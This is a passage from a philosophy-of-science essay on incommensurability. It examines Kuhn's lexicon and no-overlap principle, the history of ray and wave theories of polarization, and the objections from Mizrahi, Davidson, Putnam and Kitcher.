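Kuhn's later version concerns kind terms, words such as "planet", "gold" or "liquid" that name classes of things that obey common laws. A scientific community shares a structured set of kind terms, which he called its lexicon. People learn these terms in sets. Nobody can learn what a liquid is without learning to tell liquids from solids and gases, and physics students learn "force" together with "mass" and "weight" by applying Newton's laws to examples.

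Kuhn died in 1996, leaving an unfinished book, *The Plurality of Worlds*, that was published in 2022. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, uses it to argue that Kuhn did not think of a concept as a list of features. On this reading, a person learns a kind by learning to see which things are alike, until the members of each kind form a cluster with empty space around it. Similarly, most people can tell two sisters' faces apart without being able to list the differences. Two people may rely on different features and still share a concept, as long as they sort the same things into the same clusters.

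The empty space between clusters leads to what Kuhn called the no-overlap principle. Two kind terms in one lexicon may share members only if one kind includes the other. A spaniel can be a dog because all spaniels are dogs, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. The principle holds because people expect certain behavior from members of a kind. Someone who identifies a lump of metal as pure gold expects it to melt at 1,064°C, and someone who identifies it as pure silver expects 962°C. If the lump could belong to both kinds, a person who identified it as both would have to expect it to melt at two different temperatures.

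Taken literally, the rule is too strict. Mercury is both a metal and a liquid, although many metals are solid and many liquids are not metals. Kuhn presumably meant the rule to apply only to kinds that compete to classify the same thing in the same respect. Which kinds compete can change. In McDowell's account of Kuhn's example, chemists in 1750 thought being liquid was part of what made something water. After the 1780s they treated solid, liquid and gas as physical states that one substance can pass through, so a single chemical kind could cover water, ice and steam. McDonough's *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* goes further, criticising the whole picture of scientific kinds on which Kuhn's later version depends.

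Kuhn's best-known example is "planet". Ptolemy used the word for the bodies that wander among the fixed stars as they circle a motionless Earth, so the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. Copernicus classed the Sun as a star and the Earth as a planet. If a Ptolemaic astronomer reads "Planets orbit the Sun" with his own meaning of "planet", the sentence implies that the Sun orbits itself. Kuhn concluded that nobody could state what Copernicans mean by this sentence without giving up the Ptolemaic concepts.

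Suppose the astronomer tries to add the new kind to his lexicon under another name, such as "solar planet". Mars belongs to both kinds, but the Sun belongs only to the old one and the Earth only to the new one, so neither kind includes the other. He would then expect Mars to circle the Earth because it is a planet, and to circle the Sun because it is a solar planet. These expectations are incompatible, so he cannot simply add the new kind.

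This shows that the two kinds conflict, but not that a Ptolemaic astronomer could not understand Copernicus. He had names for the Sun, the Earth, Mars and the rest, and he knew what it meant for one body to circle another. He could therefore state the claim that Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all circle the Sun, and then deny it. Kuhn partly concedes the point in his last book. McDowell reports that Kuhn accepted that historians can trace the individual bodies through the Copernican revolution, but denied that they can trace the kind.

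The list of six names leaves out something important, because it gives no guidance about a seventh. When William Herschel found an unfamiliar wandering body in 1781, astronomers could ask whether it was a planet and, if so, expect it to circle the Sun. But the Ptolemaic astronomer seems to lack a habit of classification more than the ability to think a particular thought, so "planet" is a weaker example of a missing concept than the relativity of simultaneity.

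Kuhn called this kind of incommensurability "local" because it affects only a small group of connected words. Both theories predict where Mars will appear on a given night, and an observer can check both predictions against the same sky. McDowell argues that Kuhn held the local view from the start, and that critics misread the 1962 book as being about whole languages.

### What modern physicists cannot say

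By 1993 Kuhn was describing incommensurability as a limit on what people can express. He wrote that some of Aristotle's propositions are "simply ineffable" in a modern lexicon, even one enriched with more Newtonian vocabulary. Kuhn thought modern readers misstate Aristotle when they take him to mean, as they usually do, that a body's motion is proportional to the force on it or that a vacuum is impossible. Words such as "motion" got their meaning from Aristotle's way of dividing up the world, and Newton's lexicon cannot accommodate those divisions.

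If Kuhn is right, later people can lack concepts that earlier people had, as well as the reverse. A physicist who has learned only Newton's lexicon, for example, lacks some concepts that an educated Greek had. Future knowledge might therefore require concepts that nobody has now, and the people who have that knowledge might still be unable to say some of what people say today.

Aristotle's propositions are ineffable for someone who has only the modern lexicon, but Kuhn came to understand them by learning Aristotle's. He thought all historians of old science have to become bilingual in a similar way. Incommensurability is therefore a case of missing concepts that people can acquire, and it doesn't support the idea of a permanent barrier.

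A person who knows both lexicons still cannot merge them. A historian can reason about Mars as Ptolemy did or as Copernicus did, but she will contradict herself if she uses both meanings of "planet" in one argument.

Kuhn also concluded that there is no common scale for judging Newton's physics closer to the truth than Aristotle's. This is harder to accept, because measurements of the speed of light settled around a single value while physicists changed their minds about the ether, and it would be odd if that had nothing to do with how fast light travels. Kuhn could reply that only the numbers converged, not the accounts of what exists. That may be right about the ether, but scientists would still have made a good deal of ordinary progress, such as measuring the speed of light more accurately.

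### Predictions that cannot contradict each other

Under Feyerabend's logical definition, two theories are incommensurable when neither can be deduced from the other and no prediction deduced from one can agree with or contradict a prediction deduced from the other. He reasoned that the words in a prediction take their meaning from the theory behind it. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian may both predict that a ball will fall. In Feyerabend's view, the Aristotelian means that the ball's impetus will push it toward its natural place, and the Newtonian means that gravity will pull it toward the Earth's centre of mass. Because they mean different things by the same sentence, they would only appear to contradict each other if one predicted that the ball would fall and the other that it would not.

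It then becomes unclear why the theories are rivals at all, an objection that Sankey credits to the philosopher Dudley Shapere. Feyerabend answered that a new theory can undermine an old one by predicting something the old one cannot explain. His example was Brownian motion, the endless jiggling of tiny grains in still water. Scientists had known about it for decades without treating it as a refutation of classical thermodynamics, which describes heat without mentioning molecules. It counted against classical thermodynamics only after Einstein used the theory that heat is the motion of molecules to predict how the grains would wander, and the physicist Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction.

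This point is valuable even to someone who rejects the rest of Feyerabend's view. People can have evidence for years and lack the concepts to see what it is evidence for. Fizeau's measurement of light in moving water was a similar case.

The general claim seems too strong. Fresnel, Lorentz and Laue explained the drag of light in incompatible ways, but anyone could compare their formulas with the same shift in Fizeau's bands. Feyerabend accepted that supporters of incommensurable theories may agree on the numbers, but held that they give those numbers different meanings. Even so, scientists can use the shared numbers to compare much about the theories, which fits Kuhn's local version of the claim better.

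The two men also disagreed about which theories can be incommensurable. Feyerabend applied the term only to universal theories, which imply something about everything that exists. He denied that Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories were incommensurable, since they concern only the heavens.

Philosophers also use the term "methodological incommensurability" for a difference in standards of evidence, which is a separate matter. Many people at first rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain why bodies attract one another, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to do. They could fully understand Newton's claim and still think he had left out the main thing. Kuhn thought that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, so no rule settles every dispute.

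People who share all the relevant concepts can still have a long and stubborn scientific dispute, as Cassini and Rømer did over Jupiter's moons. Such a dispute is therefore poor evidence that anyone lacks a concept.

### What was a ray of light?

In the early 1990s Kuhn urged Jed Buchwald, a historian of physics who had studied under him, to try the no-overlap principle on the change from ray optics to wave optics. It is a good test because able people on both sides worked on the same phenomena at the same time and left detailed calculations. Buchwald was hardly a neutral judge, but he disagreed with Kuhn's claim that the wave theory came out of a crisis in optics. Buchwald (2016), in *Thomas Kuhn*, reports that there was no crisis when Thomas Young proposed his version around 1800. The ray theory of polarization that the wave theory later conflicted with did not exist yet.

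Buchwald thinks the dispute was fundamentally about whether light consists of separate rays that someone could in principle count, or of a surface that spreads through space. Textbooks usually describe it as a dispute between particles and waves. Newton had defined a ray as the smallest part of light that can be stopped or let through on its own. According to NYU's *Malus and Polarization*, a set of lecture slides on an earlier book by Buchwald, the French physicist Étienne-Louis Malus believed in light particles but wanted to keep the question of whether rays exist separate from the question of what they consist of.

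Some crystals, such as calcite, split a beam of light into two, called the ordinary and the extraordinary beam, so a person looking through the crystal sees double. In 1808 Malus looked through such a crystal at reflected light and found that one of the two images disappeared when the crystal was in certain positions. Reflection had changed the light in some way, and he called the change polarization.

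NYU's *The Rise of the Wave Theory of Light* compares a ray, as Malus and his successors understood it, to a stick with a cross-piece nailed to it at right angles. The cross-pieces point in random directions in common light, such as sunlight, and all point the same way in a polarized beam. Polarization was therefore a property of a beam, and it made no sense to call a single ray polarized. On this view, the intensity of a beam was the number of rays in it.

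Malus's law says how a polarized beam divides when it enters a crystal. If the beam contains N rays, and φ is the angle between its polarization and a particular plane in the crystal, then:

rays in the ordinary beam = N cos²φ

rays in the extraordinary beam = N sin²φ

At 30 degrees, 750 rays out of 1,000 go into the ordinary beam and 250 into the extraordinary one. The two numbers always add up to N, the total number of rays. At 0 degrees, all the rays go into the ordinary beam and the extraordinary image disappears.

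Reflection from glass was more complicated, and Malus explained it by dividing the rays into groups. When common light strikes glass at a suitable angle, some rays turn their cross-pieces one way and bounce off. A proportional number turn theirs the other way and enter the glass. The remaining rays also enter the glass, but their cross-pieces still point in no particular direction. The beam inside the glass is partly polarized, which for Malus meant that it contained both rays that line up and rays that do not.

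In 1811 François Arago looked at the sky through a thin sheet of mica and a crystal, and saw two images, one greenish yellow and the other purplish red. NYU's *Arago and Biot* describes how Jean-Baptiste Biot explained these colours by counting rays. He supposed that the mica affects A of the rays in a polarized beam and leaves the other U unaffected. Let i be the angle between the beam's polarization and the mica's axis, and α the angle between the beam's polarization and the crystal.

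Biot first assumed that the mica splits the affected rays into two beams, as a thick crystal does. In that case, with i at 45 degrees and α at zero, half of the affected rays should end up in the ordinary image. But Biot found that the image vanished at those angles. He therefore supposed that the mica turns the affected rays through twice the angle i, which gives:

rays in the ordinary image = U cos²α + A cos²(2i − α)

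With i at 45 degrees and α at zero, the second term is zero, so the image vanishes for any colour whose rays are all affected. To explain why thickness matters, Biot proposed that a ray's cross-piece swings back and forth inside the mica, and that the sheet's thickness determines where the swing stops.

### The same numbers without any rays to count

For Fresnel, who developed the wave theory in the same years, a ray was just a line showing which way a wave is going. Nobody can count such lines, because there is always room for another between any two. Intensity is proportional to the square of the wave's amplitude. Polarization is the way the wave vibrates at a given point. Every point on the wave has a ray through it, so a single ray can now be polarized.

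Malus's law still holds. A vibration of size a, at an angle φ to the plane in the crystal, has components of a cos φ in one direction and a sin φ in the other. Squaring them gives a² cos²φ and a² sin²φ. At 30 degrees the ordinary beam again gets three quarters of the light and the extraordinary beam one quarter, but this calculation doesn't involve counting anything.

Fresnel took several years to reach this view. In 1816, according to NYU's *The Wave Theory*, he found that two beams from a crystal do not interfere if their polarizations are at right angles. For a while he thought that light in general vibrates partly along its direction of travel and partly across it. By about 1821 he had decided that it vibrates only across, and that all light is polarized at every instant. In his view, common light changes its polarization too quickly for anyone to notice. Malus had described common light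 as a disorderly crowd of rays, so the two men meant different things by "common light".

Fresnel also had a different explanation of the colours in mica. The mica divides the vibration into two parts at right angles, which travel at different speeds, so that one falls behind the other. The second crystal brings them back into the same direction, where they interfere. If δ is the delay, written as an angle with 360 degrees for a whole cycle, the fraction of the light in the ordinary image is:

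cos²α − sin 2i · sin 2(i − α) · sin²(δ/2)

This looks nothing like Biot's formula, but the two are closely related. Divide Biot's number by the total, N = U + A, and replace U by N − A:

cos²α − (A/N) [cos²α − cos²(2i − α)]

The expression in square brackets equals sin 2i · sin 2(i − α), so the formulas agree exactly if A/N = sin²(δ/2). Biot's formula uses the fraction of rays that the mica turned, while Fresnel's uses a delay between two parts of a wave.

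Despite this agreement, the two theories classify light differently. Suppose that i is 45 degrees and the delay is a quarter of a cycle. Then sin²(δ/2) is one half, and by Biot's formula half the rays point one way and half point at right angles to it. The ordinary image contains half the light at every angle of the second crystal, as it does with common light. The rays do not all point the same way, so a ray theorist would not call the beam polarized. For Fresnel it is completely polarized, because the direction of vibration rotates steadily. He could also distinguish it from common light with his rhomb, a glass block in which light reflects twice. The rhomb makes circularly polarized light vibrate along one line but leaves common light unchanged.

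Fresnel's kind "polarized" therefore includes some beams that a ray theorist would class as unpolarized and excludes others. His "polarized" and the older "unpolarized" overlap, but neither includes the other, so nobody can use both in one lexicon. Buchwald found this partial overlap between the two theories' kinds when he and Kuhn drew up a tree of the kinds of light, and the differences showed up in what people did with their instruments. Polarization is a much better example than "planet", because a ray theorist who had only the word "polarized" and a crystal could not pick out the beams that Fresnel had in mind.

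It also explains some puzzling misunderstandings. The Scottish physicist David Brewster accepted that Fresnel's formulas worked and, according to NYU's study questions on Buchwald's book, concluded that their terms had to stand for groups of rays. Wave theorists made the opposite mistake. They attacked the particles and forces that many of their opponents believed in, and found it hard to see that a ray theorist often needed only to count rays. Foucault's discovery that light travels more slowly in water than in air was evidence against Newton's particles, but not obviously against counting rays.

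Brewster's case shows that an intelligent expert can use a new formula, get the right answers and still misunderstand what the formula is about. It doesn't show that he was incapable of understanding Fresnel. Physicists did learn the wave theory, and some of them had presumably first learned optics in terms of rays.

### Which evidence survived the change?

Buchwald and Smith (2001), in *Incommensurability and the discontinuity of evidence*, ask which older evidence still counted once physicists had adopted the wave theory of light. They find that the evidence for geometrical optics, the study of how light travels through lenses and off mirrors, still counted, but the evidence for the ray theory of polarization did not. They regard the second result as a model case of incommensurability in the sense Kuhn wanted.

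The law of refraction shows why geometrical optics survived so easily. When light passes from air into water at an angle, the ratio of the sines of the two angles is always about 4/3. On the particle theory, this ratio is the speed in water divided by the speed in air. On the wave theory, it is the speed in air divided by the speed in water. The theories give opposite accounts of why light bends, but measured angles support the law on either theory. An optician who designed telescopes by drawing rays through lenses could keep using the same drawings.

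Malus, by contrast, used the brightness of reflected and refracted beams to work out how many rays belonged to each group. Once physicists stopped believing in countable rays, his measurements no longer supported any conclusion about such groups. The measurements were still good. Students still learn the cosine law, and Biot's formula gives the right intensities when given the right fraction. So "discontinuity of evidence" should be taken to mean that physicists kept their data but could no longer use it to support many of their earlier conclusions.

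Physicists could still compare the two theories. Buchwald suggests comparing how well each scheme of kinds fits the results instruments produce. A crystal or a mirror sorts light into kinds, and a new device may produce light that fits none of the existing ones. A scheme is weak if existing devices keep producing results that don't fit its categories, or if new devices do so as soon as they are built. Physicists can notice this without a neutral language. Buchwald is unsure how far the approach extends beyond laboratory science, since Kepler had no apparatus that could sort planets as a crystal sorts light.

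### Does a change of reference prove a change of concepts?

Examples like these may be persuasive without amounting to a general argument. In *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, Mizrahi looks for such an argument and finds none. He takes Kuhn to infer that concepts are incompatible from a change in what a word refers to. For example, "planet" referred to the Sun for Ptolemy but not for Copernicus, so their concepts must be incompatible. Mizrahi replies that "kid" refers to a young goat in zoology and to a child in everyday speech, yet nobody concludes that the two are incommensurable.

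Pointing to words that scientists have dropped does not explain incommensurability either. Designers of desktop computers use the term "WIMP" for an interface with windows, icons, menus and a pointer. Tablet designers do not use the term, but both machines work on the same principles of computing.

Incommensurability requires two sets of kinds that compete to classify the same things. Mizrahi is right that a change of reference is not enough. But "kid", which can mean a child or a young goat, does not threaten the no-overlap principle, because no animal is a kid in both senses and nobody expects children to grow horns. The two meanings of "planet" both apply to Mars, and they carry conflicting expectations about it. McDowell, answering other critics, distinguishes vocabularies that compete in this way from those that merely differ. Neuroscience and general relativity share little vocabulary,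 but a scientist can accept both because they apply to different things.

A referee told Mizrahi that he had the argument backwards, because incompatible concepts are supposed to be evidence for a change of reference. He answered that this leaves the incompatibility itself without support. Nobody can observe a concept, so people have to infer the incompatibility from something. His demand for evidence is fair, and the history of optics partly meets it. Biot's calculations depended on adding up groups of rays, and nothing in Fresnel's theory corresponds to adding up rays. Historians can see this in the equations without first deciding what "ray" referred to.

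Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from reference. Two people can contradict each other as long as they are talking about the same thing, even if they describe it differently. Sankey's *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* argues from this that people can directly compare the claims of supposedly incommensurable theories. Kuhn partly agreed. McDowell quotes his view that "gold" has referred to the same sort of stuff throughout its history, because people everywhere could recognise gold and point to it. Kuhn thought "water" was different, because chemists came to apply the word to ice and steam and changed its place in their classification of substances. But shared reference shows only that two people can disagree, not that they understand each other.

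Mizrahi's historical objection is harder to dismiss. Kuhn's supporters draw mostly on a few famous episodes in physics and chemistry, and other episodes look different. The ancient physician Galen thought blood passes from the right side of the heart to the left through pores in the wall between them. In the sixteenth century, Andreas Vesalius looked for the pores and could not find any. Realdo Colombo then proposed that blood reaches the left side through the lungs instead. William Harvey argued that blood circulates through the whole body, but could not see how it gets from the arteries to the veins. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi used a microscope to find the connecting vessels in frogs' lungs.

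Each of these anatomists inherited problems from earlier ones, and Malpighi's discovery filled a gap in Harvey's theory without replacing it. Mizrahi claims only that it is hasty to generalise from a few chosen cases, not that this history refutes Kuhn. The anatomists seem to have lacked an answer rather than a concept, since Harvey knew what a connecting vessel would be and said he had not seen one.

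Mizrahi also questions whether the famous examples involved real rivals. He points out that Copernicus's system competed less with Ptolemy's than with Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun circles a motionless Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Brahe could therefore say that most of the planets orbit the Sun and still deny that the Earth moves. This makes it even less likely that people who believed in a motionless Earth could not understand the Copernican claim.

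A defender of Kuhn can answer that only some scientific revolutions involve incommensurability. Mizrahi replies that the thesis then cannot explain or predict anything, and is about as informative as the observation that some discoveries turn out to be frauds. That is too harsh. Most fevers are not malaria, but a diagnosis of malaria still explains the fevers of people who have it. Similarly, the conflict between two ways of sorting light explains why Brewster misread formulas he could use, and why only some of the evidence lost its relevance. But incommensurability has to be established case by case, in both past and future science.

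The cases that pass this test are also odd. Kuhn explained in modern English what Aristotle meant by "motion", and the philosopher Donald Davidson wondered how anyone could do that with an idea that supposedly cannot be translated.

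## If an idea cannot be translated, how can anyone understand it?

Translating a sentence means restating it in one's own language, and Kuhn seemed to do this for ideas he had declared untranslatable. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, calls him "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and points out that he says it in the language people speak after it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same objection in 1981, calling it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo had incommensurable ideas and then explain them in detail.

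Putnam also argued that incommensurability would have absurd consequences. He reasoned that if nothing we can say matches what a seventeenth-century scientist meant by "temperature", we cannot translate the scientist's language and so cannot interpret the noises he makes. We would then have no grounds for thinking that Galileo, for example, was a speaker or even a person, and could regard him only as an animal whose noises happened to resemble Italian.

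If this is right, it is a problem for Kuhn's history and also for the claim that people in the future will have concepts that people today lack. Nobody could make sense of that claim, since nobody could say what would count as evidence for it.

### Davidson's argument

A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts through which a person, a culture or a period understands the world. Davidson asked what it would take for two people to have different schemes. French and German speakers can share a scheme if their languages translate into each other, so he identified a scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another. On his account, two people have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails, completely or in part.

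If travellers meet creatures that make elaborate noises and cannot translate any of them, it is not clear why they should think the noises are speech. In Davidson's example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present herself as believing exactly that. The travellers could hardly attribute such specific beliefs and intentions to the creatures without translating what they say. Any evidence that the noises cannot be translated is therefore equally good evidence that they are not a language.

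Davidson admits that this comes close to making his conclusion true by definition, so he looks for another test of what counts as a language. He considers whether a language organises the world, and objects that organising something means arranging the things in it. A person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, and would be baffled if told to organise the closet but not its contents. Similarly, to find that another language sorts things differently, we have to identify the things it sorts, which means translating a good deal of it.

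Another suggestion is that a language, or a theory stated in it, fits experience. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible experience is simply true. A foreign scheme would then be one that is largely true but that we cannot translate. He doubts that this makes sense, because of a test that the logician Alfred Tarski set for theories of truth. For every sentence of a language, the theory has to yield a statement like this one:

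"La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the French sentence. If a sentence has no translation, we have nothing to put there. Davidson concludes that our understanding of truth in a language depends on translation.

Davidson then turns to partial failure of translation. Two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The speaker may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. But to reach it, his friend has to assume he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and it is moving. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks nobody can interpret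 anyone without it.

The same choice arises whenever people seem to think differently from us. We can say that they have different concepts, or that they share our concepts but have different beliefs. Davidson argues that no general principle or evidence can force us to say that their concepts differ. He does not conclude that everybody shares one conceptual scheme, because that claim would make sense only if it also made sense to say that schemes differ.

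### Learning a language without translating it

*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) replies to Davidson and Putnam that Kuhn and Feyerabend meant a failure of translation between the vocabularies of two theories, each a small part of a language. Davidson and Putnam instead imagine a failure between an old theory and English as a whole. In Kuhn's local version of the claim, translation fails only for a few terms defined through one another.

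Kuhn did once hold the kind of view Davidson attacked, however. According to Sankey's *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993), Kuhn's later, local thesis has little in common with his original one. The local thesis is the one worth assessing.

On the local version, people can discuss both theories in English. Medieval physicists explained the flight of a stone by its impetus, a force the thrower gives the stone that keeps it moving. Newton's mechanics has no such force, because a moving body needs no force to keep going. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, comes close, but it is not a force. Feyerabend explained in English what "impetus" meant, and then showed that nobody could define it using Newton's principles. This is coherent, just as it is coherent to explain in English why a move in chess has no equivalent in draughts.

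The reply answers Putnam, but it makes incommensurability less dramatic. If English contains both vocabularies, an English speaker who learns both has all the concepts involved. English also acquires new vocabulary all the time. Sankey says that changing a language to translate a sentence is not strictly translation, but he admits that the boundaries of a language are fluid. So whether an idea can be translated into English depends on the date. English speakers in 1850 had no way to say that simultaneity depends on the observer's motion, but later speakers extended the language so that they could.

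A second reply denies that understanding requires translation. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, traces how Kuhn came to this view. In 1970 he answered his critics by saying that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution can become translators, but he later decided that he had been describing language learning. Kuhn's *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982) therefore distinguishes translating an old theory, which may be impossible, from interpreting it. An interpreter may at first know only their own language, and works out the meaning of a text they can't understand by learning the language it is written in.

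Feyerabend pointed out that people can learn a language "from scratch, as a child learns" it, without going through their native language. Sankey adds that if understanding a language required translating it into an earlier one, no child could learn a first language. Nobody could have made the first translation between two languages either, because the translator had to understand both beforehand.

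Kuhn also set a high standard for translation. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he uses the word to mean a nearly mechanical replacement of one string of words by another that is true in exactly the same circumstances. Even everyday sentences fail this standard. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) borrows the example of "the cat sat on the mat". A French speaker has to choose between *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, depending on the kind of floor covering, so no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where the English one is.

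But a French speaker can learn what "mat" means in about a minute, so failure of translation in Kuhn's sense is weak evidence that an idea is hard to understand. Cases where the learner also has to learn new laws or a new way of classifying things matter more, and Kuhn thought these impose a lasting burden. Because the no-overlap principle keeps the two lexicons apart, a bilingual person always has to keep track of which community she is talking to.

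Putnam's worry about Galileo the noisy animal also assumes that understanding requires translation. But people can recognise a language before they understand any of it. Archaeologists knew around 1900 that the marks on clay tablets from Crete were writing, but nobody could read the script, now called Linear B, until 1952. The language turned out to be an early form of Greek, which scholars could translate, so the example doesn't show that untranslatable languages exist.

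Davidson's argument that translation can't fail completely has a related weakness. He may be right that we could never confirm that something completely untranslatable was a language. Sankey objects that this doesn't make the idea of such a language meaningless, because what makes something a language is a separate question from how we could tell. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objects to the same step.

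### What is left of Davidson's argument?

Davidson seems right about charity, as long as it doesn't have to extend to scientific theories. Sankey objects that charity is a bad policy for these, since many have been deeply mistaken. A historian doesn't need to assume that an eighteenth-century chemist was right about combustion, but she does need to assume that he was right about his flasks, candles and mice, or she could not work out what his theory was about. Davidson's claim that people can identify disagreements only against a background of agreement therefore still holds, and Kuhn's local version of incommensurability is consistent with it.

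Davidson's claim that nothing can force us to separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs also has some merit, and an example from Kuhn supports it. Suppose one student learns what "mass" means through Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then finds by observation that gravity is proportional to mass. Another student learns "mass" through the law of gravity and finds the second law by experiment. They agree about every measurement. If the Moon then strays from its predicted path, the first student can consider changing the law of gravity but not the second law, which is part of what she means by "mass". The other student can consider changing the second law but not the law of gravity. The same law is part of one student's concept and one of the other's beliefs, and nobody would have noticed this difference if the Moon had stayed on its predicted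 path.

So there is no general way of drawing the line, but people may still have good reasons for drawing it in a particular place. Davidson thinks that the man who said "yawl" probably uses the word differently. Fresnel called some beams completely polarized that ray theorists refused to call polarized, although both sides could see the same images through the same crystals. Davidson's method suggests that they meant different things by "polarized", since otherwise we would have to conclude that competent experimenters could not see what was in front of them.

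Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that Davidson refuted only one notion of a scheme, taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine, on which a scheme is a language whose sentences its speakers mostly hold true. For Kuhn, a scheme is instead a way of classifying things that a person needs before having any beliefs about them, and it limits which beliefs the person can have. On this notion, physicists in 1700 could neither accept nor reject the claim that light is circularly polarized, because the claim was not available to them. Davidson's argument about languages that are "largely true but not translatable" does not address this possibility, but his demand for a shared background still applies to anyone who wants to show that it actually occurs.

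### A chain of languages

Davidson considers an objection that bears directly on future knowledge. Saturnian might translate into English, and Plutonian into Saturnian, even though Plutonian does not translate into English. Small differences between neighbouring languages could add up, just as neighbouring shades on a paint chart can look the same although the chart runs from white to grey. A long chain of languages would then end in one whose concepts were entirely alien to us.

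This could not happen if every translation were perfect, because anyone could then put Plutonian into Saturnian and the result into English. Each step must lose a little. Suppose that one sentence in twenty drops out each time, at random, so that the fraction left after n steps is 0.95ⁿ. After two steps about 90 per cent is left, so most of the Plutonian would still reach English. After fourteen steps less than half is left, and after sixty less than 5 per cent. Real losses would not be random, since connected terms would tend to drop out together, but the example shows how good translations between neighbouring languages can lead to a very bad one between the first and last.

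Davidson replies that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, or we might assume that he was telling us so. But then we would wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

That worry is fair at a first meeting, when the words we took to mean "I am translating" might mean "I am singing along", but it would be much less convincing after years of successful trade with Saturn. If Saturnians regularly read Plutonian manuals and then repaired machines they previously couldn't fix, we would have good reason to think they understood Plutonian, even if we didn't understand it ourselves. The reply also concerns only how we could recognise the last language in the chain, so it doesn't show that no such chain could exist.

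The worry is weaker still if the speakers are separated by centuries instead of planets. English speakers in the year 3000 may have concepts that nobody could express in today's English. But each generation would have raised the next, and parents and children would have understood each other well enough that nobody had reason to doubt the children were speaking a language. That gives us a reason to expect the speakers in 3000 to have a language, whether or not we could translate it. They may not be that hard to translate, since languages can keep a great deal in common for a long time.

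The history of physics contains a short chain of this kind. Kitcher, in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, notes that historians of medieval physics see the theory of impetus as a stage between Aristotle and Newton. Its supporters thought, like Aristotle's followers, that a moving stone needed something to keep it going, but like Newton, they did not think the surrounding air had to push it.

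A person can also work through the chain one language at a time, even where translation fails. Someone who has learned Saturnian can learn Plutonian from a Saturnian teacher and keep her new concepts as she goes, while a translator has to fit everything back into the language of the previous planet. The chain therefore models missing concepts well, but not a permanent barrier, unless learning all the languages takes longer than a lifetime.

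### When one word picks out two things, or nothing

People can disagree about a thing they describe differently, as long as their words refer to the same thing. On causal theories of reference, what a word refers to depends on how its use traces back to a thing in the world, not just on what speakers believe about that thing. According to McDowell, philosophers usually suppose that these theories therefore rule out incommensurability.

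In Kitcher's example, Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams used the name "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. People who have never heard of Uranus can now talk about Neptune because their use of the name goes back to that decision. But a name introduced this way may refer to nothing. Astronomers used "Vulcan" for the planet that Le Verrier proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, and there was no such planet.

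Scientific words often fall between "Neptune", which names a real planet, and "Vulcan", which named a planet that turned out not to exist. Kitcher imagines a famous millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who wants some privacy and hires an impostor to lead her public life in a new town. A neighbour who thinks there is only one Eustacia is talking about the millionairess when he promises to introduce a guest to the celebrated Eustacia Evergreen, but about the impostor when he says that Eustacia has invited him to go skiing.

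Kitcher thinks the chemist Joseph Priestley did something similar with "dephlogisticated air". Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that a fire in a closed jar goes out when the air can absorb no more of it. Priestley heated a red powder, then called the calx of mercury, and obtained mercury and an unfamiliar gas in which things burned unusually well. On his theory, the powder had become a metal by taking phlogiston out of the air. Things burned well in the remaining air because it could absorb more phlogiston. On the modern account, the powder is mercury oxide, and heat splits it into mercury and oxygen.

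If "dephlogisticated air" means air with the phlogiston removed, it refers to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. But Priestley reported that mice lived well in this air, and that after he breathed it his chest "felt peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards". He and the mice were breathing oxygen.

Kitcher assigns a reference to each use of the phrase separately, choosing the reading that best explains why Priestley said what he did. When Priestley infers from his theory that the gas left after heating the powder must be dephlogisticated air, he is relying on the definition, and the phrase refers to nothing. When he describes the mice, he is talking about the gas in front of him, and the phrase refers to oxygen. Kitcher calls the set of ways a community fixes a word's reference its "reference potential". Chemists also had more than one way of fixing the reference of "inflammable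 air". They made it by pouring acid on metal and by passing steam over hot iron, and they correctly assumed that both methods gave the same gas, now called hydrogen.

The uses can't always be sorted. If Priestley had said that dephlogisticated air makes a candle burn brightly because it contains so little phlogiston, he would have been reporting an observation and applying his theory at the same time. Kitcher accepts that some uses may be undecidable, but thinks a short list of candidates is enough to compare two theories. The history he describes supports this view. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues had little trouble understanding their opponents, and the English chemist Henry Cavendish even explained how to translate between his terms and Lavoisier's.

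Kuhn replied that preserving reference is not enough for translation. A modern version of Priestley's text would have "oxygen" in one sentence and a phrase that refers to nothing in the next, and would lose the connection that made him think his theory explained the gas. Kitcher agrees that no modern term has the same reference potential as Priestley's. Kitcher's method is enough to decide which of Priestley's statements were true, but a reader who wants to understand why Priestley found them convincing has to learn to think in terms of phlogiston for a while.

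Sometimes even a single use of a word may not settle on one thing. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hartry Field argued that "mass", as Newtonians used it, partially refers to two quantities in Einstein's theory. Proper mass is the mass of an object as measured by someone moving along with it. Relativistic mass grows with speed. For an object with proper mass m₀ moving at speed v, it is:

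m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

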